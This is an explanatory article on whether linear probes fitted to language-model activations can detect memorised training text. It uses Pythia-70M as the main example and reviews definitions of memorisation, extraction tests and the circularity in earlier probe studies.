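# Linear probes for memorised text in language models, and whether they generalise to unseen sequences

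## Memorised text, hidden states and linear probes

A language model can memorise parts of its training text well enough to reproduce them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that sorts inputs into two classes using a weighted sum of the numbers inside a neural network at one stage of its computation. Researchers fit such probes to language models to distinguish memorised text from other text. It is hard to tell whether a probe has learned something that memorised texts have in common or has only learned to recognise the particular texts in its own training set.

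The MIT licence is a short legal notice that accompanies much open-source software. Its permission clause begins "Permission is hereby granted, free of charge", and the wording hardly varies between copies. Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters, predicts that wording well. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) reports scores that work out to a typical probability of 0.54 for each correct next token of the licence, against 0.02 for a Wikipedia passage about Python. A model that predicts a text this well can probably continue much of it from the opening words.

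A memorisation signature is a pattern in a model's internal states that appears across unrelated texts the model has memorised. If Pythia-70M has one, the same pattern should appear when it processes the licence, a stock line of Python code or the dummy Latin of *lorem ipsum*. Rupa and Andy looked for a signature in Pythia-70M and two larger models and found one in all three, though a network with random weights shows part of the same effect.

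Pythia suits this work because outsiders can inspect nearly everything about it. *Pythia* (2023) introduced the suite and included memorisation among its first case studies. The eight models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same data in the same order. The data is the Pile, which *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) describes as a curated collection of English documents containing 300 billion tokens. The smallest model memorises least. In a pilot on 1,000 sequences, *Beyond Frequency* (2025) found that memorisation rose roughly threefold from the 70-million-parameter model to the 12-billion-parameter one. Even a small model can memorise a licence if the text is repeated in its training data. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (Arnold, 2025) found that memorisation in the related GPT-Neo models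 rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data.

### Log-probability per token

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. To score a whole text, one feeds it to the model, notes the probability of each token that actually comes next, takes natural logarithms and averages them:

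log-probability per token = (1/n) × [ln P(token 1) + … + ln P(token n)]

where each probability takes account of all the tokens before it. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The score is never above zero, and closer to zero means better predicted. Suppose the three tokens that follow some phrase have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. Their logarithms are −0.105, −0.693 and −0.916, and the average is −0.57 nats.

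Raising *e* to the score gives the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens. Rupa and Andy measured −0.624 nats per token for the MIT licence on Pythia-70M, which gives a probability of 0.54. The Wikipedia passage scored −3.754, which gives 0.023. The typical correct token is therefore about 23 times as probable in the licence as in the Wikipedia passage. Among other familiar texts, the header of the GNU General Public Licence (GPL) scores −0.467, which gives 0.63, and the BSD licence scores −1.987, which gives 0.14.

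An average of this kind doesn't show how the poorly predicted tokens are distributed. A score near −0.62 can come from a text in which every token has a probability of 0.54, or from one in which nine tokens in ten have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth has a probability of 0.002. A model would reproduce the second text in long, exact stretches separated by errors. The score is therefore only an indirect measure of recall, which is the model's production of a memorised text. A more direct test, which Arnold uses, is to prompt the model with the first part of a training text and check whether the continuation matches the original word for word. Researchers use several definitions of what counts as memorised.

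### The residual stream

Pythia is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer begins by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in the input. Its layers then revise these vectors one after another. Every layer has an attention part, which lets one position in the text draw on earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. The layer adds the outputs of both parts to the vector already there:

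h(d) = h(d−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

The running sum h is called the residual stream. The Bau Lab credits the idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the final layer, the model converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

Depth is the point in the stream where one takes a reading. Depth 0 is the output of the initial lookup, depth 1 is the output of the first layer, and so on. Pythia-70M has six layers, so each token position offers seven readings, each a vector of 512 numbers. In Pythia, the vector at depth 0 depends only on the token itself, so two texts that end in the same token have identical final vectors there, and no probe could use those vectors to tell the texts apart. Anything that reflects a longer passage has to come from later depths. Layers add to the stream without overwriting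 it, so one layer's contribution can remain readable several layers later unless another layer cancels it.

A passage of a hundred tokens yields a hundred vectors at each layer, but a probe needs a single vector as input. Rupa and Andy use the vector at the last token. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position can contain information from the whole passage. They place each text after 24 different short, neutral lead-ins and record one vector for each. The common alternative is mean pooling, which averages the vectors over all positions. Pooling keeps traces that appear in the middle of a passage and fade by its end, but it dilutes information concentrated at one position.

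A probe at the last token and a probe that pools across positions can give different results. Rupa and Andy retrained Pythia-70M so that a last-token probe would fail, but pooled probes still worked, and they had to extend the training to pooled vectors. A negative result at one position is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### Fitting the probe

Write h for the chosen vector. A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds the products together with a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability:

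p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the list of weights, and p is the probe's estimated probability that the text belongs to the memorised class. If the total is above zero, p is above one half and the probe classifies the text as memorised. Scaled to length one, w is called the probe direction, and the probe's output depends only on how far the activations lie along it. Logistic regression chooses w and b to make the known labels as probable as possible, while the language model stays fixed.

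Take four texts and pretend that the residual stream has two numbers in place of 512. The memorised texts are the MIT and Apache licences. The comparison texts, which supply the negative class, are rewritten versions in the same legal style that the model has not memorised. The activations here are invented:

| Text | Class | h | w·h after one step | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT licence | memorised | (3, −1) | 2 | 0.88 |
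| Apache licence | memorised | (−1, 3) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Rewritten MIT | comparison | (1, −3) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Rewritten Apache | comparison | (−3, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |

Neither number alone separates the original licences from the rewritten texts. The Apache licence's first number is −1, lower than the rewritten MIT text's 1, and the MIT licence's second number is −1, lower than the rewritten Apache text's 1.

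The fit starts with w = (0, 0) and b = 0, so every text has p = 0.5. With y = 1 for memorised texts and y = 0 for the others, the direction of steepest improvement for w is the sum of (y − p)h over the four texts. The memorised pair contributes half of (2, 2), and the comparison pair contributes minus half of (−2, −2), so each adds (1, 1) and the total is (2, 2). For b, the sum of (y − p) is zero, so b stays at 0. A step of half the total gives w = (1, 1). The probe now adds the two numbers in h, and after this one step it classifies all four texts correctly.

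A second step of the same kind lengthens w to about (1.24, 1.24) and moves the probabilities to 0.92 and 0.08. The direction of w stays the same, (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length one. When two classes separate perfectly, as here, the weights would keep growing indefinitely, so logistic regression usually includes a penalty on large weights.

The model has also memorised a fifth text, the GPL header. If its activation is (2, 1), the probe with w = (1, 1) gives a total of 3 and a probability of 0.95, correctly classifying the text as memorised. If its activation is (−2, 1), the total is −1 and the probability is 0.27, so the probe gets it wrong. We can't tell from the first four texts which will happen.

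This problem is much worse for real probes, because they have far more dimensions than texts. Seven memorised texts and seven comparison texts, each after 24 lead-ins, make 336 vectors. In 512 dimensions, a flat boundary can generally split 336 points into any two groups, even groups chosen at random. We should therefore expect perfect accuracy on the texts used in fitting even if memorisation leaves no trace, so Rupa and Andy score each text with a probe fitted on the others.

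### Decodable and used information

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) surveys the method and describes it in general terms. A model produces a vector for some input, and a second classifier, the probe, predicts a property of interest from that vector. Early studies chose linguistic properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If a probe succeeds on new examples, the property is decodable, meaning that the vector contains information about it. If the probe is linear, its success also shows that a weighted sum is enough to extract that information. A linear probe's failure is harder to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

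Memorisation is an unusual property to probe for because, unlike the nouns in a sentence, it can't be identified by reading the text. The same paragraph may be memorised by one model and new to another. A probe has to work from the model's activations, which also carry information about the text's subject, style and vocabulary. If the memorised examples are mostly licences and the comparison examples are mostly news, a probe that only detects legal prose will score very well. Using rewritten versions of the memorised texts for comparison reduces this problem but does not quite eliminate it. One of Rupa and Andy's rewrites of the MIT licence begins "Authorization is hereby withheld, universally and permanently", which matches the style of the original but reverses its meaning.

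A probe can also produce an answer that the model has not computed. *Reason to Rote* (2025) gives an example from addition. A linear probe trained to predict the answer from a model's hidden states can memorise that a 1 and a 7 go with an 8. By memorising enough such pairs, it could reach 50 per cent accuracy on new sums even if the hidden states do not contain the answer.

Hewitt and Liang, whose work Belinkov discusses, measured this tendency by giving probes random labels that they could only learn by rote. Linear probes did much worse on the random labels than on the real ones, while more flexible classifiers did well on both, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. This reason is weaker for memorisation, which is a property of whole passages. Belinkov points out that the random-label test suits properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend it to whole sentences.

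Even a sound result doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. The model and the probe are trained separately, and nothing in the fitting connects the probe direction to the model's next prediction. Belinkov reports evidence on both sides. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at examples that test subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech by repeatedly fitting linear probes and deleting the directions they found. High probe accuracy before the removal did not reliably mean that the model's predictions got much worse afterwards.

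Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a given property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to detect the property in the models' representations. Similarly, a memorisation signature might be a by-product of repeated exposure to a text, while other parts of the network produce the recitation. Even high probe accuracy cannot show whether the signature contributes to recall. Testing this requires an intervention that changes the activations and measures whether recall changes too.

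### Why read activations at all

Testing a model's outputs takes fewer resources than probing its hidden states, and is the natural way to check whether the model will recite a text. Output tests are also imperfect, however. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) planted 20 text and 20 image examples in a model and documented cases where the verdict on memorisation depended on the test. The paper uses the word "probe" for output tests, such as average log-probability over a fixed window.

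The best-developed reason to examine a model's hidden states is to audit claims of deletion. A developer who must remove personal or copyrighted text can train a model to stop producing it, and the model will then pass a test of its outputs. Rupa and Andy tested deletion on a very small transformer with nine planted codes. MEMIT, a published weight-editing method, cut the lowest probability among the nine from 0.98 to below 0.0001, yet a probe's best score on held-out examples stayed at 100 per cent. This result is a reason to doubt the deletion, but it does not show that anyone could recover the codes. In a related experiment on the same kind of network, with a single planted secret, 50 steps of further training on unrelated background text did not revive the secret.

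A probe might also flag passages that a model is reciting as it writes, or show that a benchmark's questions were in the training data and that the scores are therefore inflated. Neither use is well established. Like the deletion audit, both need a probe that works on texts nobody has labelled for it.

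## Deciding which texts count as memorised

A probe's outputs are only as meaningful as the labels it was trained on. If the model predicts the texts labelled as memorised well and the comparison texts badly, the probe may detect predictable text in general. A probe trained on old training documents and newly written ones may detect when a text was written. Researchers define memorisation in several ways, and these definitions classify even ordinary texts differently.

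### Presence, extraction and counterfactuals

The loosest criterion is presence in the training data. Presence is necessary, because a model can't have memorised a text it wasn't trained on, but it is far from sufficient. A network with 70 million parameters, for example, can't store more than a small part of 300 billion tokens. Presence is also hard to define, because the training data may contain a copy with different spacing or one changed word. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, count near-duplicates as present, since the model was trained on the content. They set a maximum distance between token sequences and treat a text as absent only if nothing in the training data is within that distance of it.

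Most measurements rely on extraction, which tests whether a model can continue the opening of a training text (the prefix) with the original wording (the suffix). The model usually decodes greedily, always taking the most probable next token. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tried prefixes of 50 to 500 tokens and required the next 50 tokens to match. Extraction increased with prefix length, model size and the number of copies of a text in the training data. The same text can therefore fail the test with a short prefix and pass with a longer one. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) treats memorisation as broader than extraction, covering the recovery of training text from a model by any means. On that view, successful extraction is evidence of memorisation, but a failed attempt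 is only weak evidence against it.

A single token can make a memorised text fail a greedy test. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. After a 50-token prefix, the model gets the first 36 tokens of the suffix right. It ranks the correct 37th token second, so greedy decoding picks a different token and then diverges from the original. Given the correct 37th token, the model would have ranked every later token in the true suffix first. When the model instead samples from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, it produces the whole suffix 16.2 per cent of the time.

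Hayes and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a probability. A text is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent attempts produce the suffix at least once with probability p or more. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, the condition is

1 − (1 − q)^n ≥ p, which gives n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

If the probability q of the model producing the suffix in one attempt is 0.162, 17 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Calculating q requires no sampling, because q is the product of the probabilities of the suffix's tokens, which can all be obtained in one pass through the model.

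The same product links extraction to log-probability per token. A 50-token suffix with q = 0.162 averages −0.036 nats per token. At the MIT licence's average on Pythia-70M, −0.624, a 50-token stretch would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. That figure is probably too low for a later stretch of the licence, because the average includes opening words that a prefix would supply. Still, a model can predict a text very well on average and almost never reproduce it in full when sampling.

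Neither presence nor extraction shows that the model predicts a text well because the text was in its training data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define memorisation as exactly that difference:

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

"Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models" trained 400 models for each of three datasets, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300. A document's score is the average accuracy on it of the models trained on it, minus the average accuracy of the rest. Accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's first choice is correct, given the true tokens before them. An announcement typed in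 capital letters scored 0.65, so training on it raised accuracy by 65 percentage points. A stock-options notice written from a template scored only 0.04, because the models not trained on it were still trained on near-copies.

The counterfactual definition is the closest to the everyday idea that a model has stored a text. It also takes the most compute, because estimating it directly requires many training runs. Rupa and Andy's labels do not use it.

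### A baseline from text outside the training data

Cooper and colleagues argue that reproduction of a training text is evidence of memorisation only if the model does much worse on similar text that it never saw. They illustrate this with an existing method that counts a sentence as memorised if it can find a prompt, shorter than the sentence, that makes the model produce it. On Llama 2 13B, the method finds such a prompt for the ice-hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". It also finds one for a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data ended. Llama may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but this method can't establish that.

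Their remedy is a matched comparison. The researcher collects texts that are known to be absent from the training data and that resemble the candidates in source, format and length, then scores both sets by the same procedure. For each candidate, one counts how many of the N absent texts score at least as high:

p-value = (1 + number of absent texts scoring at least as high) / (N + 1)

If only four of 5,000 absent texts equal or beat a candidate, the candidate's p-value is 5/5,001, or about 0.001. If the absent texts are a fair match for the candidates, a researcher who accepts only candidates with p-values of 0.001 or less will wrongly accept at most about one absent text in a thousand.

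A test on Wikipedia used OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. The candidates were 5,000 passages from entries dated before the model's cut-off in December 2023, and the absent texts were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. Given a 50-token prefix, greedy decoding reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54 per cent of the candidates and 1.84 per cent of the absent texts, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction can be explained without memorisation. With 50-token suffixes, the rates fell to 0.74 and 0.04 per cent. The 0.04 per cent came from a single match, whose text turned out to be in the training data.

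For whole books, Cooper and colleagues used a later book by the same author as the comparison text. They paired *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which came out after Llama 3.1's cut-off, and removed the later book's quotations of older works such as Poe's "The Raven". The threshold was the probability of the best-predicted 50-token passage that remained. On Llama 3.1 70B, thresholds for four such pairs ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this standard the model has memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent of the book would be generated word for word within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues now use "extractable memorisation" only for text that both exceeds the threshold and appears within a realistic number of attempts.

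A prompt-based test can confirm that a text is memorised, but a text that fails the test may also be memorised if the chosen prompt doesn't elicit it. This makes it hard to choose negative examples for a probe, which also needs texts that the model has not memorised. Only texts from outside the training data are unmemorised by definition.

### Four test cases

The table uses four short texts to show how much the definitions differ. Its verdicts are inferences from the definitions and from published patterns, assuming a model large enough to recite a well-known speech.

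| Text | In the training data | Greedy extraction | Repeated sampling | Counterfactual memorisation | Matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous speech | Yes, in many copies | Yes | Yes | Low for any one copy | Above it |
| New licence in stock phrases | Not as a whole | Model may complete it, but nothing to extract | Same | None | Helps to set it |
| Counting sequence | Probably | Yes | Yes | Near zero | Level with it |
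| Rare string seen once | Yes | Usually not | Perhaps, after many attempts | High if learned, otherwise zero | Above it if learned |

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the sequences memorised by Pythia models trained on a deduplicated Pile into three categories. A sequence counts as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduces the next 32 exactly. The three categories are recitation, where the Pile contains more than five copies of the sequence; reconstruction, where the sequence follows a template that repeats or counts upwards; and recollection, which covers everything else.

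The model recites the speech, but the speech's counterfactual score is low because removing one copy from the training data leaves all the others. Removing every copy would give a high score, so whether the speech counts as memorised by this measure depends on whether researchers remove a single document or every document that contains the same wording.

Suppose a lawyer writes a new licence after a model is trained, using familiar sentences about permission and warranty in a new order. The licence falls outside the taxonomy because the model never saw it. But the model may predict it nearly as well as the MIT licence, and a researcher who looked only at likelihood would then call it memorised. Whether a text counts as present in the training data also depends on the length of the passage one looks up. Most of the new licence's 10-token passages appear in the training data, although the full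 licence does not.

Prashanth and colleagues list "181 182 183 ..." as a reconstruction and point out that a model can complete such a sequence perfectly even if it never appeared in training. A matched comparison would use counting sequences absent from the corpus, which the model would presumably complete just as well. Extraction tests therefore count the sequence as memorised, while the counterfactual test and the matched baseline do not.

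If a model reproduces a rare string that it saw once in training, it must be recalling the string. A random guess at ten random digits would be right once in 10¹⁰ tries. If a model that saw the digits once gives them a probability of 10⁻⁴, that is a million times higher than chance, but the model would still need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of producing them. Models probably remember most such strings much less well. Prashanth and colleagues found that Pythia models are less likely to memorise a seldom-copied sequence if it contains rare tokens. Zhang and colleagues found low counterfactual scores for the hardest texts, because even the models trained on those texts could not predict them.

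The smallest Pythia model, Pythia-70M, reproduces about 411,000 sequences from the Pile. Of these, 88.12 per cent are recitations, which appear many times in the Pile, 7.40 per cent are reconstructions and 4.49 per cent are recollections. Between this model and the 12-billion-parameter one, the number of recollections rises from 18,468 to 249,733, while the number of reconstructions nearly doubles. The true share of reconstructions is probably higher, because the rules recognise only two sorts of template, and Prashanth and colleagues note that much of the recollected code follows other patterns. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) tests different groupings of the same categories, some with a separate class for guesses.

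### Labelling by likelihood

For their main experiments, Rupa and Andy label texts by log-probability per token. For Pythia-70M, they count a text as memorised if it scores above −2.0 nats, a typical token probability of 0.14. They put a rewritten text in the comparison class if it scores below −3.0 nats, a typical token probability of 0.05. For GPT-2 Medium, the cut-offs are −1.5 and −2.5 nats.

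On Pythia-70M, this screen kept seven of the nine candidate texts. The Wikipedia passage about Python did not qualify as memorised. The Python shebang, a stock first line for scripts, passed at −1.565, but its rewritten version scored −2.675 and was too predictable to use as a comparison. Some of Rupa and Andy's experiments apply only the −2.0 cut-off, so they keep the shebang and use eight texts. The BSD licence cleared that cut-off by 0.013 nats and is in both sets, but a cut-off of −1.9 would have excluded it.

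The rule takes little compute and works on any model whose probabilities are available, but nothing shows that an average of −2.0 indicates memorisation. At that average, a 50-token passage has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Cooper and colleagues' thresholds for books, spread over 50 tokens, are much stricter, at between −1.24 and −0.97 nats per token. The two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable, because a 70-million-parameter model predicts unseen prose worse than a 70-billion-parameter one does, so its baseline, the average log-probability it gives unseen text, would be lower. Measuring that baseline would require running the same model on a sample of unseen text. Rupa and Andy's rewritten licences are presumably unseen, but the screen keeps only those that the model predicts badly, so they can't show how well it predicts unseen legal prose in general.

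Likelihood may also work least well on the sort of text that fills these pools, which includes very heavily copied material such as open-source licences. Prashanth and colleagues used perplexity, another measure of how well a model predicts a text, to compare memorised and non-memorised sequences on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. The two groups' perplexities differed most among sequences with about six copies in the Pile and were nearly indistinguishable among heavily copied sequences.

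On GPT-2 Medium, several snippets from a pool of supposedly unmemorised code scored between −1.12 and −1.41, well within the memorised range. Rupa and Andy conclude that the model had memorised these snippets, but the scores would look the same if the snippets were simply easy to predict.

### The pool of 30 Pile documents

Rupa and Andy acknowledge that a likelihood screen does not establish that a text was in the training data. To settle membership, they built a second pool from the Pile. They sampled 4,000 documents and scored each one on Pythia-70M by log-probability per token and by the share of continuation tokens that match the model's top prediction. Each prediction for the second score is made given the true text up to that point, so a mistake at one position does not affect the next.

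This share is a less strict measure than an extraction test. In Hayes and colleagues' example, 49 of the 50 suffix tokens were the model's top prediction, so the passage would score 0.98 even though greedy extraction fails on it.

Rupa and Andy ranked the documents by this share. The top 30 became the memorised class, with an average of 0.980. Two separate blocks from the bottom of the ranking became comparison texts, and the one used as the negative class averaged 0.353. The model gets more than a third of the tokens right even in that block, as one would expect when so many tokens are punctuation or common words. Both blocks match the memorised class in their mix of sources, so code is compared with code. Of the 30 memorised documents, 28 come from GitHub and two from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. The high proportion of code fits Prashanth and colleagues' finding that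 Pythia models memorise a larger share of code than of ordinary prose in all three of their categories.

The new pool is about four times the size of the old one, its documents are certainly in the Pile, and nobody had to write the comparison texts by hand. A probe also does well on it. But the comparison texts are training documents from the Pile too, and the two classes differ in how well the model reproduces them. Looking up membership therefore confirms that the positive texts were in training, but it doesn't mean that the probe learns to detect membership. The probe could pick up anything that goes with easy reproduction, such as the number of copies, internal repetition or a rigid template.

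The two groups also come from opposite ends of the ranking. Comparing the top 30 documents with others ranked just below them would be a harder test, and closer to the cases an auditor would be unsure about.

### Predictable text

Rupa and Andy ranked texts by the share of tokens the model reproduced, because ranking by likelihood favours boilerplate. Repetitive text with few distinct tokens has low entropy, meaning that each token carries little information on average, so a model will give it a high likelihood whether or not it has stored the text. But ranking by the share of tokens reproduced has the same problem. A model that can count will get nearly every token of a counting sequence right, which puts the sequence at the top of the ranking even if the model hasn't memorised it. In the Wikipedia test, greedy decoding also produced matches on text from after the cut-off.

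Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, measured how closely reproduction follows entropy. They gave a model 100 tokens of training text and counted the edits needed to turn its next 50 tokens into the true ones. For individual passages on OLMo-1B, entropy and the number of edits had a correlation of about 0.6. When they pooled all passages with the same number of edits and computed the entropy of each pool, the correlation rose to 0.97. The pooled correlation was 0.92 on the deduplicated version of Pythia-70M. The pooled results show a real regularity, but memorisation labels apply to single texts, so the correlation for individual passages is more relevant. At 0.6, entropy accounts for a little over a third of the variation between passages, so it can confound a label but doesn't determine it.

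Perfectly reproduced text also has a narrow vocabulary. For a larger OLMo model, all such passages together contained only about a thousand distinct tokens. A probe could therefore recognise these passages by their tokens without detecting anything about their storage in the model.

Huang and colleagues found the same linear relation, with a correlation of 0.965, in benchmark questions written after the OLMo model's training. The passages it came close to reproducing had very low entropy, such as a data table of repeated zeros. Their fitted lines put the entropy of perfectly reproduced text at 3.7 bits for training data and 2.2 bits for the benchmark. The model thus reproduces some training text that is more varied than the unseen text it can complete, as one would expect if it had stored some of its training text. However, benchmark questions differ from web text in other ways. Huang and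 colleagues also compared training and held-out documents from the Pile on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. There the two lines gave similar values for a mixed sample (6.2 and 6.3 bits) and for Wikipedia (2.9 and 3.0 bits), but very different values for web pages.

Arnold estimated the structural complexity of passages and found that GPT-Neo models memorised simple passages more often than complex ones when the Pile contained fewer than ten copies. With hundreds of copies, complexity made almost no difference. On this evidence, predictability is a smaller concern for the MIT licence, which appears many times in the training data, than for a GitHub file that ranks near the top of 4,000 random documents.

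### The missing comparison

Sorting Rupa and Andy's texts by predictability and by membership leaves one cell of the table empty:

| | In the training data | Outside the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted well | Well-known licences; top 30 Pile documents | None |
| Predicted badly | Bottom-ranked Pile documents | Rewritten licences |

In both pools, Pythia-70M predicts the memorised texts well and the comparison texts poorly. We also need text that it predicts as well as the memorised set but that was never in its training data, which neither pool contains. If a probe fitted on the existing pools classified such text as memorised, we should conclude that it detects predictability. If it grouped the new text with the comparison texts, we would have much stronger evidence that it detects a trace of storage.

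The Pile dates from 2020, so later documents are the obvious source of unseen text. A researcher could rank recent GitHub files by the same reproduction share, keep those near 0.98 and discard any with near-duplicates in the Pile. Many would be discarded, because new code borrows heavily from old code. Ordinary prose would yield few replacements. OLMo 2 is several hundred times the size of Pythia-70M, yet it produced only one exact 50-token match on 5,000 later Wikipedia passages, and that match came from contaminated text. Most of the remaining files would probably be counting sequences, tables and machine-generated code, which look little like a licence, so the memorised class would need to include similar templates.

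## Earlier probes and what their accuracy scores show

Other researchers fitted probes to memorised text before Rupa and Andy did, and one reported an accuracy of 99.9 per cent. That score could mean that memorised texts share a signature, that the labels can be predicted from the wording, or that the same passages appear in both the training and the test data. To decide between these explanations, a reader needs to know where the labels came from and how the researcher split the texts.

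### Labels from a single neuron

The figure of 99.9 per cent comes from *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024), a study of Pythia-1B. Slonski collected 100 texts that the model predicts with very high confidence, including speeches, Bible passages, licences and nursery rhymes. He paired each with an unmemorised text of similar style and length, for example a famous speech with an obscure one.

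Slonski then labelled individual tokens by hand, taking at most 100 from any text and skipping the parts of famous texts that the model had not memorised. Where a word spans several tokens, he kept only the last, because after "gira", for example, the model can predict "ffe" without remembering the passage. He ended up with 10,000 tokens, half of them memorised.

His next step was to look for neurons that separate the two halves. A neuron here is one of the intermediate numbers that a layer's feed-forward part computes from the residual stream. Pythia-1B has 8,192 of them in each of its 16 layers. Slonski ranked them by Cohen's d, which measures the distance between two averages in units of the spread within each class:

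d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD_pooled

SD_pooled = √{[(n₁ − 1)SD₁² + (n₂ − 1)SD₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}

M, SD and n are the mean, standard deviation and number of tokens in each class. Slonski treats a d of 1 as effective separation, which is a lenient standard. If both classes follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold at d = 1 classifies only 69 per cent of tokens correctly, and reaching 99 per cent accuracy requires a d of about 4.7. His best single neuron, in layer 10, did reach 99 per cent.

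Choosing the best of 131,072 neurons inflates its accuracy score, and the 10,000 tokens come from only about 200 texts. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain 99 per cent accuracy. The bigger worry is that the neuron may respond to something else the famous texts have in common, such as being easy to predict. Slonski found activations that do this, including one in the residual stream that has a correlation of about −0.7 with the probability of the model's top prediction, whatever the reason for the model's confidence.

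To avoid choosing such a number, Slonski added texts that the model can predict for other reasons (repetitions, regular patterns and well-known facts) and labelled them as not memorised. Rupa and Andy's pools include no such texts. Slonski doesn't report accuracy separately for the added texts, so we can't tell how accurately his chosen neuron classifies them.

### Why the 99.9 per cent is circular

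Slonski chose neuron 1857 in layer 10 and used it to label a much larger set of texts. He ran the model on 200,000 samples, about 400 million tokens, from SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of training text, leaving out the code. Where the neuron's activation stayed on the memorised side of a threshold for at least ten tokens in a row, he labelled those tokens as memorised. He labelled runs on the other side as unmemorised. He kept a million tokens of each class and trained new probes on them, some linear and some with a hidden layer.

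These labels record what neuron 1857 did, and the probes read activations from the same network. The neuron starts from a weighted sum of the residual stream:

neuron input = v·norm(h) + c

Here v and c are weights learned in training, and norm rescales the stream to a standard size. Slonski shows values from −6 to 2 for another neuron in the same layer, so he must have recorded this sum before the layer's nonlinear step, whose output never falls below about −0.17. Apart from the rescaling, his labeller is therefore itself a linear probe. A second linear probe on the stream entering layer 10 could agree with it almost perfectly by copying v, even if neuron 1857 responded to religious vocabulary rather than memorised text.

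The results from earlier layers are more informative, because a probe there can't simply copy v. Accuracy is already very high at layer 3, so the stream at that point must contain much of what later drives the neuron. However, Slonski made the task easier by discarding every run shorter than ten tokens, which removed most of the borderline cases. He also acknowledges that his memorised class leans towards books, speeches, licences and disclaimers, while the other class can be any kind of text, so a probe could score well by recognising the kind of text.

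A further doubt is that Slonski took the training and validation data from the same labelled dataset and does not say whether he kept whole texts apart. If he split individual tokens at random, almost every validation token had a neighbour from the same passage in the training data. Keeping documents apart would not fully solve the problem, because the same memorised disclaimer may appear in thousands of them. A test of generalisation has to exclude every copy of the tested passage from the training data. Rupa and Andy aim to do this with a leave-one-out test, which scores each text with a probe fitted on all the others.

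Slonski's better evidence comes from curated pairs of memorised and unmemorised texts from the same sources, on which a probe with a hidden layer stayed near 100 per cent accuracy. He did not use the neuron to choose these texts, so the circularity is weaker. But he doesn't say whether the pairs are separate from the 100 he used to find suitable neurons. If they are the same pairs, he selected the labelling neuron for its success on the test set. If they are new, the result is good evidence that the probe generalises to unseen passages, although the probe is nonlinear.

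### False positives and the effect of context

Some of the sequences that neuron 1857 labelled as memorised had an average loss above 2. This means their average log-probability per token was below −2.0 nats, the cut-off that Rupa and Andy use for Pythia-70M. Slonski read 1,000 of these sequences and found that 79.2 per cent contained a memorised template with a few unpredictable items, such as names. He counts these as correct. Another 10.6 per cent were calls to action, such as "Click here to", and 7.4 per cent were disclaimers. He regards both groups as false positives, and he could not explain the remaining 2.8 per cent. Because he examined only high-loss sequences, the percentages don't give an overall error rate.

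The neuron and the probes agreed on all these sequences, and Slonski concludes that the probes are not at fault. That is partly fair, but their agreement confirms that the probes learned to match the neuron even where it was wrong.

His remedy was to fit a second probe with graded labels. Unmemorised tokens get a label of 0, and tokens in the memorised class get

label = (1 − min(loss, 2)/2)²

A loss of 0.2 gives a label of 0.81, a loss of 1 gives 0.25, and a loss of 2 or more gives 0. The probe's average output fell from 0.91 to 0.27 on the misclassified tokens, but only from 0.94 to 0.82 on correctly classified ones. The new probe partly predicts loss, which one can calculate from the model's outputs without a probe. Slonski himself objects to detecting memorisation by loss because common phrases also have a low loss, but a stock disclaimer that the model predicts perfectly would still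 get a label of 1.

The preceding text can also distort the original probe's output. Slonski placed five memorised speeches before an unmemorised one and measured the probe's output, on a scale from 0 to 100, over the first 20 usable tokens. The output rose from 0.2 to 52.0 at layer 9 and from 0 to 25.1 at layer 15, even though the model's predictions hardly changed. A high output near the start of a passage may therefore be due to the passage before it.

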